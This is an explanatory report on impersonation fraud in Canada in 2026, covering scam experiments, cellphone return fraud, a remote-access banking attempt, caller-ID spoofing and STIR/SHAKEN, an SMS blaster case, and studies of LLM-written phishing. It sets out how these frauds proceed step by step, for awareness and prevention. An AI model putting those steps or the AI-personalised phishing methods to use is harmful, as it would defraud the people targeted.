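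A call to the bank can't undo a transfer the victim has already made or bring back a card that a driver has collected, though it may limit further losses. The victim may also have given away the card with the bank's number on it. Many victims never call back, because the scammer keeps them talking or a second caller seems to have confirmed the story. Coffey's advice to tell one other person is useful because a spouse or friend who hasn't been listening to the caller is more likely to notice that something is wrong.

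#### What experiments have found

Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, ran one of the more realistic tests of how people respond to such approaches. They invented a US government agency, the "Retirement Protection Task Force", and contacted 644 older people in the Chicago area, whose average age was nearly 86. Using letters, emails and live calls, they told participants about suspicious activity on their retirement benefits file and asked them to confirm information. Participants did not know about the experiment beforehand.

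| Response | People | Share of all 644 |
|---|---|---|
| Did not answer or call in | 441 | 68.5% |
| Answered or called in, but were sceptical | 97 | 15.1% |
| Showed no scepticism or gave information | 106 | 16.4% |

Of the 203 people who spoke to an agent, 106 fell into the last group. Nearly three-quarters of that group gave personal information, though the agents never asked for money. Dementia explains few of these cases, since 91 of the 106 did not have it. The average participant had 16 years of education, and those who complied had slightly more, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

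The experiment also shows the danger of calling a number a scammer provides. Seventeen people rang the number in the letter or email, and 12 of them (71%) complied, compared with about half of those who answered a call. The people who rang may have believed the story from the start, and with only 17 of them, the gap could be chance. But ringing the supplied number gave them little protection, whereas a call to the real Social Security office could have revealed that the agency didn't exist.

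The evidence on scam education is weaker. Yu and colleagues found that people who complied had scored lower on a measure of scam awareness than both other groups, even after the researchers excluded participants with dementia. That fits the idea that scam education protects people, but the study did not include any teaching, and more cautious people may pay more attention to scams. The participants were also all older adults, and *Age differences in trust and fraud* (Yang, Zhang and Yu, 2024) reports that research has not settled whether older people are more vulnerable to fraud than younger ones.

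Sharevski and colleagues tested spoken warnings by calling 72 people in the United States, half of them legally blind, with a recorded scam about either credit card interest rates or Social Security numbers. Some people heard no warning first, some heard a short one, and some heard a longer one that explained the scam. Only two people pressed 1 as instructed, and both had heard the longer warning. One had trouble with a screen reader, and the other wanted to waste the scammer's time.

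The results can't support the paper's conclusion that the warnings work, because nobody in the group without a warning fell for the scam either. If that group had 24 people, a third of the total, a true compliance rate of up to about 12% would still be consistent with seeing no cases. The Chicago results also suggest that the recording was much less persuasive than a live caller. A better test of the Toronto advice would use live callers who already knew each participant's bank and the last four digits of their card, and would count how many people hung up and found the bank's number themselves.

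## Callers posing as telephone companies

A caller posing as a phone company employee needs a less elaborate story than one posing as a bank investigator, because phone companies do call their customers with offers. Toronto police described two frauds of this kind in the second half of 2026. In one, victims mail new phones to the scammers and are left with the bill. In the other, the victim gave a stranger control of a computer and then opened online banking on it. Officers interrupted that fraud on 5 November.

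### The upgrade and the return

The phone fraud is the subject of the Toronto Police Service's *Cellphone Service Provider Fraud*. The advisory has no date, but iPhone in Canada's *B.C. Rogers Customer Owes $4,000 After Falling for Cell Phone Delivery Scam* (2026) said on 20 August that police had issued a warning "this week", so it probably came out between 17 and 20 August 2026. The fraud usually goes as follows:

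1. The caller offers a loyal customer a discount, an upgrade or a free phone, and may already know personal details about the customer.
2. The caller gets into the customer's real account and orders one or more phones.
3. The phone company ships them to the customer's home.
4. The caller says that some of the phones were extra or incorrect, and supplies a label or address for returning them.
5. The customer mails the phones to the scammers and discovers the fraud when the bill arrives.

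Until the return, the transaction is a real one with the real company. According to York Regional Police's *Public Warning of Cellphone Upgrade Scam*, the phones go to the victim's home because the order comes from the victim's own account. This probably helps the scammers, since a company has more reason to question an order to an unfamiliar address than one to the address on file.

Sometimes the victim places the order. The Toronto Police Service's advisory from earlier in the summer, *Cellphone Provider Scam*, describes a caller who talks the customer through a purchase on the company's official website or app. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Cellphone Service Provider Fraud* (2026) describes callers who stay on the line while victims log in, then ask for account details or security codes. Others persuade the victim to open an account with a different company using a driver's licence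 or Social Insurance Number as identification, which gives the scammers the victim's identity details as well as a phone.

Jeannie Moss of British Columbia gave her driver's licence to a caller in April 2026 to confirm an upgrade. When the phone arrived in the wrong colour, the caller apologised, promised her a better model and sent a prepaid return label. She then received two more devices and couriered those away too. She ended up owing Rogers more than $4,000, according to Global News' *Cell phone delivery scam continues to defraud Canadians*. Someone also took out a loan of over $2,500 in her name from Affirm, a buy-now-pay-later lender, which later confirmed she would not have to repay it.

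Refusing the offer doesn't always stop the scam. KSL's *Phone return fraud* describes an American customer, Caselli, who told the caller he didn't need a phone but received one days later. Within minutes of the delivery, the same caller rang to say he had mailed it by mistake, and Caselli sent it off.

Such good timing can make the caller seem genuine. "He knew even before me that the phone arrived at my place," a Rogers customer named Rahimi said in iPhone in Canada's *Rogers Customer Loses Phone to Sophisticated Delivery Scam* (2026). But anyone who had placed the order, or could see her account, might have been able to track the delivery. In a version that the Edmonton Police Service described in 2024, scammers didn't need to track it because they told victims to call back when the phone arrived, supposedly to activate it.

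The return address may not lead police to a suspect. The earlier Toronto advisory says the label usually carries a random or third-party address, where the scammer picks up the package without the homeowner's knowledge. The August advisory instead refers to addresses that the scammers control.

### Arrests and losses

Toronto police searched a property under warrant, made an arrest and recovered "numerous" new phones and other electronics with a retail value of tens of thousands of dollars. At about $2,000 each, roughly what Rogers charged Moss per phone, that would be between 10 and 50 devices.

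Other arrests suggest that people in Canada physically handle the phones while at least some of the callers work abroad. In January 2026 the RCMP arrested a 19-year-old in Airdrie, Alberta, in connection with a false "return facility" (RCMP, 2026). In November, Edmonton police announced charges against a 31-year-old man and said their investigation had helped Pakistani authorities disrupt several suspected call centres in Lahore.

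The loss figures from the Edmonton case are hard to believe. Western Standard's *Edmonton police bust international cellphone scam linked to $20 million in fraud* reports about 100 incidents in the city in 2026 and losses of $20 million. That averages $200,000 per incident, or the value of about 100 phones per victim. Either the $20 million covers many more cases or one of the numbers is wrong.

Individual losses are usually much smaller. iPhone in Canada's *More Police Warn Rogers and Fido Customers of This Costly Phone Scam* (2026) mentions a version with "free" iPads that cost victims about $2,300. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre told Global News that reported losses to "service fraud" nationwide exceeded $17 million in the first half of 2026. The phone fraud is one of the more prominent types of service fraud, but the centre gave no separate total for it.

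If Toronto police count these cases as impersonation scams, the cases lower the average loss, which is about $17,600. Victims of other kinds of impersonation must then lose more than that on average.

### Why the customer gets the bill

A phone company that checks its records after a complaint will find an order from the customer's account, a delivery to the customer's address and no returned phone. Toronto police say some providers refuse to remove the charges for this reason.

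Rogers rejected Rahimi's fraud claim, saying that customers are responsible for whatever happens to a device after Rogers delivers it. It also said it found no evidence of a security breach on her account. In Moss's case, Rogers said that the order had passed its account and ID checks and that she had sent the phones to a non-Rogers address. As a goodwill gesture, it waived her late fees and the service charges on two fraudulently activated lines, but she still owed the price of two phones.

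This position is easier to defend when the customer placed the order herself. She agreed to buy a phone from the company, even if a stranger's lie led her to do so, and the company delivered it. Her situation resembles that of someone who makes an authorised payment to a scammer.

If the scammer placed the order, the customer may not have agreed to buy anything. Mailing the phone away doesn't show that she ordered it, and neither does a successful ID check, because these callers ask for passwords, security codes and driver's licences. The Government of Ontario's *Safe over-the-phone shopping* tells consumers that they don't have to pay for services they did not order. That gives such a customer an argument against paying, though the guidance doesn't cover someone who received a phone and then sent it to a third person.

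In the United States, Comcast also held a Philadelphia-area man named Toughill responsible for a phone worth about $1,200, according to CBS News' *Scammers posed as Comcast, convinced Philadelphia-area man to send back new iPhone*. He said a representative had told him the situation was "most likely" legitimate before he mailed the phone.

His experience supports an easily overlooked detail in the Toronto police advice, which tells people who receive an unexpected phone to contact the provider and get *written* confirmation of the return process and address. A customer who still has the phone can send it back to the company and has a good chance of avoiding the charge. Once it has gone elsewhere, the customer has to argue about who should bear the loss.

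### Disputing the charge

Toronto police advise victims to contact the provider immediately, keep all correspondence and shipping information, and report the fraud. Victims should also change the account password and PIN, and check for lines or devices they don't recognise.

If the provider refuses to cancel the charge, the customer can complain to the Commission for Complaints for Telecom-television Services (CCTS), the industry's national ombuds. The service is free, but customers must first give the provider a reasonable chance to fix the problem. According to the CCTS, the provider must stop trying to collect the disputed charges while a complaint is open, but the customer must keep paying the rest of the bill.

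How a customer words a complaint could affect whether the CCTS accepts it. The CCTS's *Wireless and Phone* says that it accepts disputes about whether a contract exists, incorrect bills, and improper collection or credit reporting. The CCTS does not accept complaints about privacy or unsolicited messages, so it is the wrong place to ask how a scammer got account details. The CCTS's guide to its rules (2024) adds that it can examine whether a provider followed its usual policies, but can't accept a complaint that merely disagrees with them.

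A customer who argues that Rogers' rule about delivered devices is unfair may therefore fail. She would do better to argue that she never ordered the phone, or that the company did not do its own identity check. She should also act quickly, because the CCTS generally has a one-year time limit.

Most complaints end in a settlement. The CCTS investigates the rest and decides whether the provider met its obligations. It can call for both a refund and compensation. In *Incorrect charge for small business wireless service* (2026), an ordinary billing dispute, the provider had to credit the customer $344.01 and pay a further sum for inconvenience. The CCTS noted that the customer had contacted the company at least seven times, so a record of calls can be useful.

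Customers who accept the findings give up any further claim over the complaint. Those who reject them can still sue, but can't use information from the CCTS process in court. The CCTS publishes only selected findings and is not bound by earlier ones, which makes it hard for victims of return fraud to judge their chances.

### Rogers' warnings

Rogers has told customers that it will never do three things, CityNews reported in November:

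- call and ask a customer to return a device it has shipped
- send someone to a customer's home to pick up a device
- tell a customer not to open a package

Like the advice to hang up and call back, these rules work no matter how convincing the caller is. The rule about home collection matches a version of the scam that South Simcoe Police, north of Toronto, described in August, where the scammer arranges for someone to pick up the device.

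The rule about unopened packages may also keep victims from seeing another of Rogers' warnings, an information sheet about return scams that the company puts inside the box. A sealed phone is presumably easier to resell, too. Rogers also displays alerts when people shop online, but the victim won't see those if the scammer places the order. The warning in the shipping emails has a better chance of reaching the victim in time.

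### The interrupted call of 5 November

In the second fraud, police say, a man contacted a Toronto resident on 5 November 2026 and claimed to represent a major telecommunications company. He said the company was improving service in the neighbourhood and needed access to the resident's computer to check the internet speed. He told the resident to install UltraViewer, a program that lets someone see and operate a computer remotely.

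Once connected, the caller said the computer had viruses and other problems that he could help remove. He then told the resident to open online banking to check that nobody had withdrawn money. Each request gave a reason for the next, and checking the account could seem like a sensible precaution.

Aguilar (2026) reports in *A resident was about to get scammed out of nearly $3 million* that officers from 32 Division arrived while the resident was on a video call with the suspect, who was getting into the bank account. They told the resident not to transfer money or authorise anything. The suspects hung up when the officers tried to speak to them, and no money left the account. Police said the fraud involved $2.9 million but didn't say whether this was the account balance or the amount the suspects planned to take.

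#### The tip from Edmonton

Edmonton police alerted Toronto's Financial Crimes Unit that a fraud was in progress. Neither force has said how Edmonton police knew. A likely source is a network of "ethical hackers", or scam baiters, who have been giving them live information since July 2025.

The hackers usually begin by posing as victims, according to Global News' *Edmonton police team up with ‘ethical hackers’ to save cyber victims millions*. They try to get into the scammers' computers, security cameras and phone lines, where they can hear calls with real victims and see the information exchanged. They pass what they find to Edmonton officers, who contact the victim's bank or local police. In one case, the officers had eight minutes' notice that someone was heading for a bitcoin machine at an Arizona gas station. They knew only the station's address, but a local patrol officer got there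 in time.

The Edmonton Police Service's *Police and partners connect with ethical hackers to stop scams* (2026) reports that by May the effort had involved more than 300 victims and prevented over $42 million in losses, or about $140,000 per victim. The largest prevented loss was $4 million, so the Toronto case would be among the biggest if it came through the same network.

It is harder for scammers to discredit uniformed officers who visit a victim's home than officers who phone. Edmonton police found that victims were often hard to convince, and that scammers sometimes listened in and told them the police were the real scammers.

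#### What remote access allows

Someone with remote control of a computer can see whatever is on the screen and use the machine much as its owner would. That may include reading email, copying files or installing more software. The CRTC's *Scam alerts* warns that this kind of access can lead to data theft, financial fraud and further damage to the system. (The CRTC is the federal regulator of telephone companies.)

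Remote access is especially dangerous during online banking because once the victim logs in, the scammer doesn't need the password. The login comes from the customer's usual computer, so the bank's check for unfamiliar devices may find nothing wrong. If the bank emails a one-time code, the scammer could read it when the inbox is open on the same computer, but would have to persuade the victim to read out a code sent by text.

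Hanging up does not necessarily end a caller's access to a computer. Officers could still see someone operating the resident's computer after the suspects ended the video call. Police advise anyone who has given a caller access to disconnect the device from the internet, contact the bank from another device, and have a professional examine the computer before using it for banking again.

### How the two frauds compare

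In the phone fraud, scammers use a customer's account to obtain phones, which they then have to collect and sell. This takes days and leaves police evidence such as addresses, labels and sometimes a room full of phones. The number of phones the company will supply on credit also limits the loss. Scammers would need 1,450 phones at $2,000 each to make $2.9 million.

A scammer with remote access to a victim's computer can transfer money out of the victim's bank account, limited mainly by the balance and the bank's checks. The victim may have only minutes to notice, whereas someone who receives an unexpected phone can call the company the next day. The phone customer can also dispute a charge before paying it, while the victim of a transfer has to try to recover money that has already gone, and the bank may not be liable for it.

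Neither police account mentions AI. The phone fraud involved the kind of well-informed caller that Coffey attributes to AI, but a stolen password would also reveal a customer's plan, bills and orders. The November caller needed little research, at least for his opening, because almost any household could believe that a phone company was improving service in the neighbourhood. Police cautioned that a video call does not prove identity, but they did not suggest that the suspects had faked the video.

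## How forged numbers and a fake cell tower reach the phone

In many of the calls described above, the victim's phone displayed a bank's real number. Call display can't prove who is calling, because the caller's side supplies the number and phone networks originally had no way to check it. Canadian carriers now check and filter many calls, but these measures don't protect against an SMS blaster, a fake cell tower that sends texts directly to nearby phones. Toronto police allege that three men used such devices around the region for several months until their arrests in spring 2026.

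### Why the displayed number can be false

When someone makes a call, their phone company sends a number to display along with the information needed to connect the call. A business with its own phone system often supplies the number itself. Any other companies that carry the call pass the number on, and the last one shows it to the recipient. The number is much like the return address on an envelope, which the post office doesn't need in order to deliver the letter and doesn't normally check.

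Callers can have good reasons to show a number other than that of the line they are using. A bank with hundreds of lines may want every call to show its main number, and a doctor calling from home may prefer to show the clinic's. Carriers therefore can't reject every call with a substituted number, even though scammers use the same feature for spoofing.

The recipient's own phone can make the forgery more convincing. If the recipient has saved the bank's number as a contact, the phone matches the incoming number to that contact and shows the bank's name, even if no name came with the call.

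In the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2026) for 4 June, Raquel Dancho, a member of Parliament, described one such call to her constituency office. The display read "RBC online banking", and her assistant found the caller very convincing but had doubts and hung up. They then called RBC directly and learned that it was a scam. Scammers have also forged the consumer support number of the CRTC, the regulator responsible for stopping spoofed calls.

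Carey Frey, chief security officer of Telus, one of Canada's largest phone companies, told the same hearing that scammers can fake calls and texts because carriers everywhere still depend on infrastructure designed decades ago. Newer, more secure systems exist, but they work fully only if every country adopts them.

### How carriers authenticate a call

Canada's main technical defence against spoofing is STIR/SHAKEN, a system that lets the caller's phone company vouch for a number in a way that the recipient's company can check. (The name is a strained acronym for "Secure Telephone Identity Revisited" and "Signature-based Handling of Asserted Information using toKENs".) The CRTC (2021) made it compulsory from 30 November 2021 for calls that travel over Internet Protocol (IP), the technology that also carries internet traffic. It works as follows:

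1. The caller's company considers what it knows about the customer and the number, and chooses one of three levels of confidence, called attestation levels.
2. It attaches a digital signature to the call. The signature covers both the number and the level, so anyone who changes either of them along the way makes the signature invalid.
3. The recipient's company checks the signature and confirms that it came from a company with permission to sign.
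4. The recipient's company can then send the result to the customer's phone, or use it to decide whether to label the call as suspicious.

| Level | What the signing company confirms | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, and the customer has the right to use the number | A bank calling from its own lines |
| B | It knows the customer, but not whether the customer may use the number | An outside call centre showing a client's number |
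| C | It received the call from another company and can't verify the caller | A call entering from a foreign network |

A company needs a token from the Canadian Secure Token Governance Authority before it can sign calls. At first the authority gave tokens only to companies with their own access to phone numbers, which excluded some resellers even though the CRTC required them to use the system. Later in 2021, the CRTC (2021) asked the authority to write new eligibility rules with the excluded companies.

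If a scammer in Canada makes a call that shows a bank's number, his phone company, if it is honest, should give the call no more than a B, because it has no record that he may use that number. If the scammer is abroad, the Canadian company that first receives the call should give it a C. The bank's own calls can carry an A, so the recipient's phone company can tell them from the scammer's even though both show the same number.

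Legitimate calls can also receive a low level. IDT Express, a wholesale phone carrier, describes an American provider whose calls connected normally until another company on the route began signing them at level C instead of A. Recipients' carriers then started to flag and block the calls, although the provider had changed nothing.

### What authentication misses

#### Older networks

The signature travels with a call over IP connections. If part of the route uses an older type of network, the signature is normally lost, and the recipient's phone company receives only the number.

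Small phone companies raised this problem before the 2021 rule took effect. Most of them connected to larger companies through older links, so they expected to pay for a system that could cover only a tiny part of their traffic. The CRTC imposed the rule anyway. It reasoned that waiting for every network to convert could leave Canadians without protection for years or decades, and that exempting some companies would weaken the system for everyone.

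The CRTC (2025) reported that by December 2025, companies with tokens were authenticating the "vast majority" of their IP calls on average. It gave no percentage. The statement doesn't cover calls that start on older networks or come from companies without tokens, and it doesn't show how many calls still have a valid signature when they arrive. In another CRTC proceeding, the phone company Iristel gave the low volume of STIR/SHAKEN data as a reason to leave it out of tracing forms. Better public figures may not come soon, because the CRTC stopped requiring regular statistics from most companies in the same December decision.

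#### Calls from abroad

If the country where a call starts has not adopted the system, the call reaches Canada without a signature that identifies the caller's phone company. The Canadian carrier can record that the call came through a foreign gateway, but it can't identify the caller. Frey said criminals route calls through such countries for this reason.

The gap could be large. Anthony Ostler, the head of the Canadian Bankers Association, told the committee that 60% to 70% of scams and frauds come from outside the country. He attributed the figure to a United Nations fraud summit, so it may not be specific to Canada. Blocking every call from abroad that shows a Canadian number would stop some of these scams, but it would also cut off Canadians who phone home while travelling.

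#### A real number in the wrong hands

A scammer who rents a phone number and displays it honestly can receive an A, because the system verifies the number, not the caller's intentions. In a July 2026 submission to the CRTC, the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG, 2026), an industry association, warned that abusive callers increasingly use legitimate phone companies and properly authenticated numbers. It asked the regulator to treat authentication and trust as separate matters.

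The 647 callback number that Jay's caller gave him may have been of this kind. A call from that number could pass every check and still come from a scammer. A check mark beside a number means only that the number is probably genuine. This is useful evidence if the number belongs to the customer's bank, but a check mark beside an unknown number doesn't support the caller's claim to work for the bank.

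Some customers may never see the result of the check. During the CRTC's original consultation, phone companies argued that the system could not serve its purpose without handsets that display the result. The CRTC still asks companies new to the system whether they send the result to their customers.

### What the CRTC requires

Canadian law generally prohibits phone companies from interfering with the calls and messages they carry. The companies need the CRTC's permission to block any, so the commission decides what they may do about fraud as well as what they must do.

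Besides authenticating calls, carriers must block or offer to filter certain calls with impossible numbers. Steven Harroun, the CRTC's vice-president for compliance and enforcement, gave 123-456-7890 as an example in a June speech, *Steven Harroun to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* (2026). This stops careless callers but not a scammer who displays a real bank's number. A duty to block or flag calls that spoof legitimate organisations is still only a proposal in the Government of Canada's *National Anti-Fraud Strategy Discussion Paper*.

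#### Tracing a call

Traceback is a way to find the source of a spoofed call. CRTC staff ask the phone company that delivered the call which company it came from, then ask that company the same question, and so on back towards the caller. Before this process began in 2021, the CRTC had to abandon many cases because it could not identify the source.

Participation was voluntary until 25 June 2026, when the CRTC (2026) made it compulsory for every company that provides voice service. Companies have to take part once they receive their first request. They must answer within two business days, unless they can justify a delay, and keep call records for at least ten calendar days.

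These time limits leave the CRTC little time. Ten calendar days usually contain six to eight business days. If every company took the full two days to answer, the CRTC could get answers from three or four companies before the next was free to delete its records, even if the CRTC began on the day of the call. A victim who discovers the fraud on a monthly statement may report it too late.

The CRTC also limits itself to 40 requests a week across the industry. Since 2008 it has received an average of 1,029 complaints a week about calls that may break its telemarketing rules, according to its June notice (CRTC, 2026), so 40 requests could trace about 4% of them. The limits do not seem to have restricted it so far, since no company had received more than five requests in a week, half the limit for each company.

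Traceback also tends to stop at the border. The CRTC decided not to make Canadian companies forward requests to foreign ones because it thought timely answers were unlikely. Its own staff can still contact a foreign company. The process is meant to enforce civil rules on unwanted calls, and Harroun told the committee that the CRTC has no mandate to investigate crimes and can share information with police only in limited circumstances.

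#### Rules for AI voices

The CRTC has separate rules for robocalls, which use automatic dialling equipment to play a recorded or synthetic voice. In June 2026 it asked whether its definition covers AI-generated voices and whether telemarketers should have to say at the start of a call that no live person is speaking.

M3AAWG supports both changes. It notes that a caller can now place thousands of AI-voiced calls through a rented online service, while the definition still refers to equipment. A disclosure rule could help with enforcement, even though someone already forging a bank's number is unlikely to obey it. An investigator can more easily check whether a call began with the required announcement than prove what the caller intended.

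### What the carriers filter

#### Blocking numbers that never call out

Banks can put numbers they use only for incoming calls on a "do-not-originate" list. Participating carriers then block any call that appears to come from those numbers. Eric Smith of the Canadian Telecommunications Association described the system to the committee in June.

This is one of the few measures that don't require judging whether a call seems suspicious. It could stop a caller from displaying the number on the back of a bank card, if the bank uses that number only for incoming calls. Toronto police were still warning about this forgery in April 2025. Either the banks had not listed those numbers, perhaps because they also call customers from them, or the calls took routes where carriers didn't apply the list.

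#### Bell's call detection

Bell, another of the country's largest phone companies, uses AI to look for suspicious calls. In September 2020, it applied for permission to permanently block calls it had verified as fraudulent. The resulting decision, CRTC (2021), allowed this on conditions that included resolving complaints within 24 hours and unblocking any number blocked by mistake. Bell's system is probably the one Harroun meant when he told MPs that an AI tool approved in 2021 had blocked billions of calls.

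In May 2025, Bell added a service called Suspicious Call Detection, which can warn customers about a call as well as block it. The company has analysed more than 4.4 billion calls with it and blocked or labelled over 540 million, or about 12%, according to Bell Canada's *Bell first carrier in Canada to detect and protect against spoofed calls*. MobileSyrup's *Spam calls are getting smarter in Canada* (2026) breaks the total down:

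| What Bell did | Calls | Share of suspicious calls |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked automatically | about 113 million | 21% |
| Labelled "Likely Fraud" or "Possible Spam" | about 426 million | 79% |

About four in five suspicious calls therefore still reached the customer's phone, with a warning. The warning can help someone who reads it before answering, but a frightened customer may ignore it, and the caller can explain it away.

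In July 2026, Bell added an AI model to detect spoofed calls, becoming the first Canadian carrier to offer one. MobileSyrup reports that scammers had by then moved from unknown numbers towards forging legitimate ones. That would make a system based on a number's reputation less useful, because a call that forges a bank's number would be judged by the bank's good reputation. The new model looks for signs of spoofing in real time, but Bell did not say what those signs are.

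Bell also published no results for the new model and no error rate for the older service. The totals count flagged calls, so they don't show how many of those calls were fraudulent or how many frauds the system missed. If only 1% of the labels were wrong, Bell would have put a warning on more than four million legitimate calls, some of which could have been real fraud alerts from banks.

The spoofing detection works on mobile phones, including those of Bell's cheaper brands such as Virgin Plus and Lucky Mobile. Customers don't have to turn it on. The announcement does not mention landlines, which receive some of the early-morning calls from fake bank investigators.

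#### Telus's estimate

Frey told MPs that the industry blocks "probably over 99%" of scam and impersonation calls and texts. He did not explain how he arrived at this figure, and a carrier can't easily count the scam calls it fails to recognise. Even a 99% success rate would let through a million of every 100 million attempts, and Frey said that enough still get through to sustain a scam industry.

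He also argued that calls like the one to Dancho's office account for a small share of the country's fraud losses, and that scammers would move entirely to digital platforms if the phone network became secure. Telus has an interest in making this argument, but the Toronto figures are broadly consistent with it. Impersonation scams had cost victims in the city $50 million by mid-October, about 15% of what all fraud would have cost at the 2025 rate, and not all of those scams involved a forged number.

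### Project Lighthouse

#### Texts that left no record

In November 2025, Telus received a tip about a suspicious text message on phones in Toronto. The message contained a link to an imitation of a real payment website. Telus searched its network logs and found no trace of it. Since people had clearly received the texts, Frey said, the missing records led the company to suspect an SMS blaster. (SMS is the standard system for text messages.)

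The industry reported the texts to Toronto police and the unauthorised use of radio frequencies to the federal department responsible for the airwaves. In an investigation called Project Lighthouse, police worked with the RCMP, two neighbouring police forces, banks and phone companies, and found that the device was operating from vehicles around the Greater Toronto Area.

On 31 March 2026, officers searched homes in Markham and Hamilton, arrested two men and seized several SMS blasters. A third man turned himself in on 21 April. Two days later, police announced the case and called it the first known use of the technology in Canada, according to Fanfair's *Unprecedented SMS Blaster Arrests*.

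Det. Sgt. Lindsay Riddell could not estimate the losses and said police were still looking for victims. She said the texts may have concerned parking fines or bills for Highway 407, a toll road north of the city, according to CP24's *Suspects in custody after SMS blaster used to send fraudulent texts*. Police would not show the seized devices, which they described as "uniquely built", and gave reporters a picture of a different device. Commsrisk's *Three Arrested in Toronto after First SMS Blaster Detected in North America* criticised this secrecy and asked why the group would need several blasters if it used only one at a time. Riddell said police were "pretty confident" that they had dealt with all the devices.

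#### Thirteen million disruptions

Police believe tens of thousands of phones connected to the blaster over several months. They also counted more than 13 million network disruptions, in which a device could not properly connect to a real tower.

The larger number counts disruptions, not people or fraudulent texts. It is nearly twice the population of the Greater Toronto Area. If 50,000 phones had connected, that would average 260 disruptions per phone. Some phones may have tried to reconnect many times, and the blaster may also have disrupted phones that never fully connected to it. Police have not explained how they counted.

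A phone that has lost its real network may be unable to call 911. Riddell said that access to emergency services "could be impacted" during the disruptions, but police did not report any failed emergency calls. The chance of needing 911 during any one brief interruption is tiny, but it is a reasonable concern across 13 million of them. The risk depends on how long each interruption lasted.

#### How a false tower attracts phones

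A mobile phone regularly searches for nearby towers and tends to connect to one that has a strong signal and appears to belong to a suitable network. A fake tower copies a real tower's identifying information. Its signal can be stronger than the real tower's because it is close to the phone, for example in a passing car.

The weakness is greatest in 2G, a mobile technology from the early 1990s. A 2G network checks the phone's identity, but the phone cannot check the network's. Later generations let the phone check the network too, so many blasters move phones to a 2G connection before sending the text. Police have not said which technology the Toronto devices used.

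The blaster sends the text to the phone by radio, and the sender can make it appear to come from a trusted organisation. The phone then returns to its real network, and its owner may notice only the message.

Telus's logs were empty because a blaster's texts never enter the carrier's messaging system, where a filter can check ordinary texts for known scam links or unusual numbers of identical messages. Since 2025, the CRTC has allowed carriers to block texts they know to be fraudulent, and one of its officials said that a broader decision would follow within weeks, according to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2026) for 16 June. Neither measure could stop a message that the carrier never handles. STIR/SHAKEN does not help either, since it applies to voice calls.

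#### What phone owners and carriers can do

Turning off 2G protects a phone from texts sent over a false 2G network. Many Android phones have a switch for this in their mobile network settings, and can still make emergency calls over 2G with it turned off. On an iPhone, Lockdown Mode turns off 2G, but it also restricts many other features because Apple designed it for people who face unusually serious attacks. Neither setting would necessarily stop a blaster that uses newer technology or prevent a false tower from briefly disrupting the phone's connection.

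A phone that still accepts 2G can connect to a fake 2G tower even if no real one exists nearby, so a carrier can't solve the problem just by closing its own 2G network. The phone itself has to block the connection. Phone makers could protect more people by turning 2G off by default in countries that no longer need it.

Carriers can also search for the devices. A blaster's messages don't appear in carriers' logs, but carriers should be able to see many phones losing service in the same area at the same time. If these interruptions move from place to place, they could show a vehicle's route. The count of 13 million disruptions presumably came from such data. Even so, more than four months passed between the first report and the arrests.

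Riddell told people not to click links in unexpected texts, and to reach their bank only through its official app or by typing its web address. This police advice works whatever technology the sender uses, because someone who follows it can receive a text from a blaster without giving the scammer anything.

#### The charges

The three men face 44 charges. Commsrisk reports that a 27-year-old from Hamilton faces 22, a 25-year-old from Markham faces 15, and a 21-year-old from Markham faces 7. The two older men are charged with mischief endangering life, which Commsrisk connects to the interruption of emergency service. According to the website Seek Your Sounds, other charges include personation, using a computer system to commit an offence, and fraud under $5,000.

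No court had yet ruled on the allegations when Frey testified on 4 June 2026. Frey thought that the individual offences were probably minor, but that so many charges together might lead to a much longer sentence.

#### AI and the stolen details

In their account of Project Lighthouse, the police do not attribute any of the fraud to AI. The method is almost the opposite of the one Coffey describes, in which callers study a victim before they phone. A blaster reaches whoever is nearby, so its operators need no names or even phone numbers. They also don't need to research their targets, because a text about a parking fine or a toll bill will seem plausible to many drivers in Toronto.

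The two methods could still be connected, since a fake bank investigator could use whatever people typed into the linked websites. The dates fit, as the blaster was operating during the winter when Coffey described better-informed callers.

But the police have not said that anyone used details stolen through these texts in a later call. The people behind the texts could have used the passwords themselves, sold them or done nothing with them. To establish a link, investigators would need to find the same victims in both sets of cases, or a caller who had the stolen details.

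## Experiments on AI-written messages and AI-made voices

An SMS blaster sends the same text to every phone it can reach. AI makes it cheap to send each person a separate message or call built on facts about that person. Researchers have tested AI's ability to collect the facts, write the message, produce a voice and hold the conversation in such a scam. The largest field experiment covered the first two. Emails that AI had tailored to each recipient drew more clicks than general emails, but far fewer than emails a person had tailored. The AI-tailored emails cost about three US cents each.

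Nobody was defrauded in the experiments, which measured things like clicks, made-up secrets and guesses about recordings. Their percentages therefore do not show how often real victims would lose money.

### Gathering facts into a profile

Most of this work uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues gave an LLM a search engine and a simple web browser and had it look up volunteers from university campuses. The tool usually read two to five pages about each person, then wrote a profile of their work, interests and colleagues. The profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases, about the right person but short on information in 8%, and about somebody else in 4%. Gathering the same kind of information by hand for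 four people took the researchers about 23 minutes per person.

The volunteers had made the search easier by stating their university and field when they signed up. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) started with only the email addresses of 7,741 employees of a German university. Their program searched for each address, read the first five results, and found public information for 4,010 of them, or 52%.

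The program therefore had no usable information about almost half the staff, even though universities publish more about their employees than most workplaces do. A retired bank customer in Toronto may have no public page that mentions their email address. But a criminal with a stolen customer list would start with more than an email address.

### Writing the message

Czybik and colleagues then used the profiles in what is probably the best test so far of AI-personalised phishing. A second LLM wrote each person an email on a suitable topic, such as a conference invitation or a research collaboration. Other employees received a general email, either a password notice written by a person or a survey invitation written by AI. A researcher experienced in phishing also wrote individual emails to 100 people, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each.

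The AI-personalised emails had a click rate of 10.0%, compared with 3.7% for the general AI-written email and 4.1% for the general human-written one. The researchers conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate. But most of the general emails went to people the program had found nothing about, and those people may click less anyway. The researchers also sent general emails to a few hundred people with public profiles, which allows a fairer comparison.

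| Public information about the recipient | AI-personalised email | General email by AI | General email by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None found | not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Least | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Most | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

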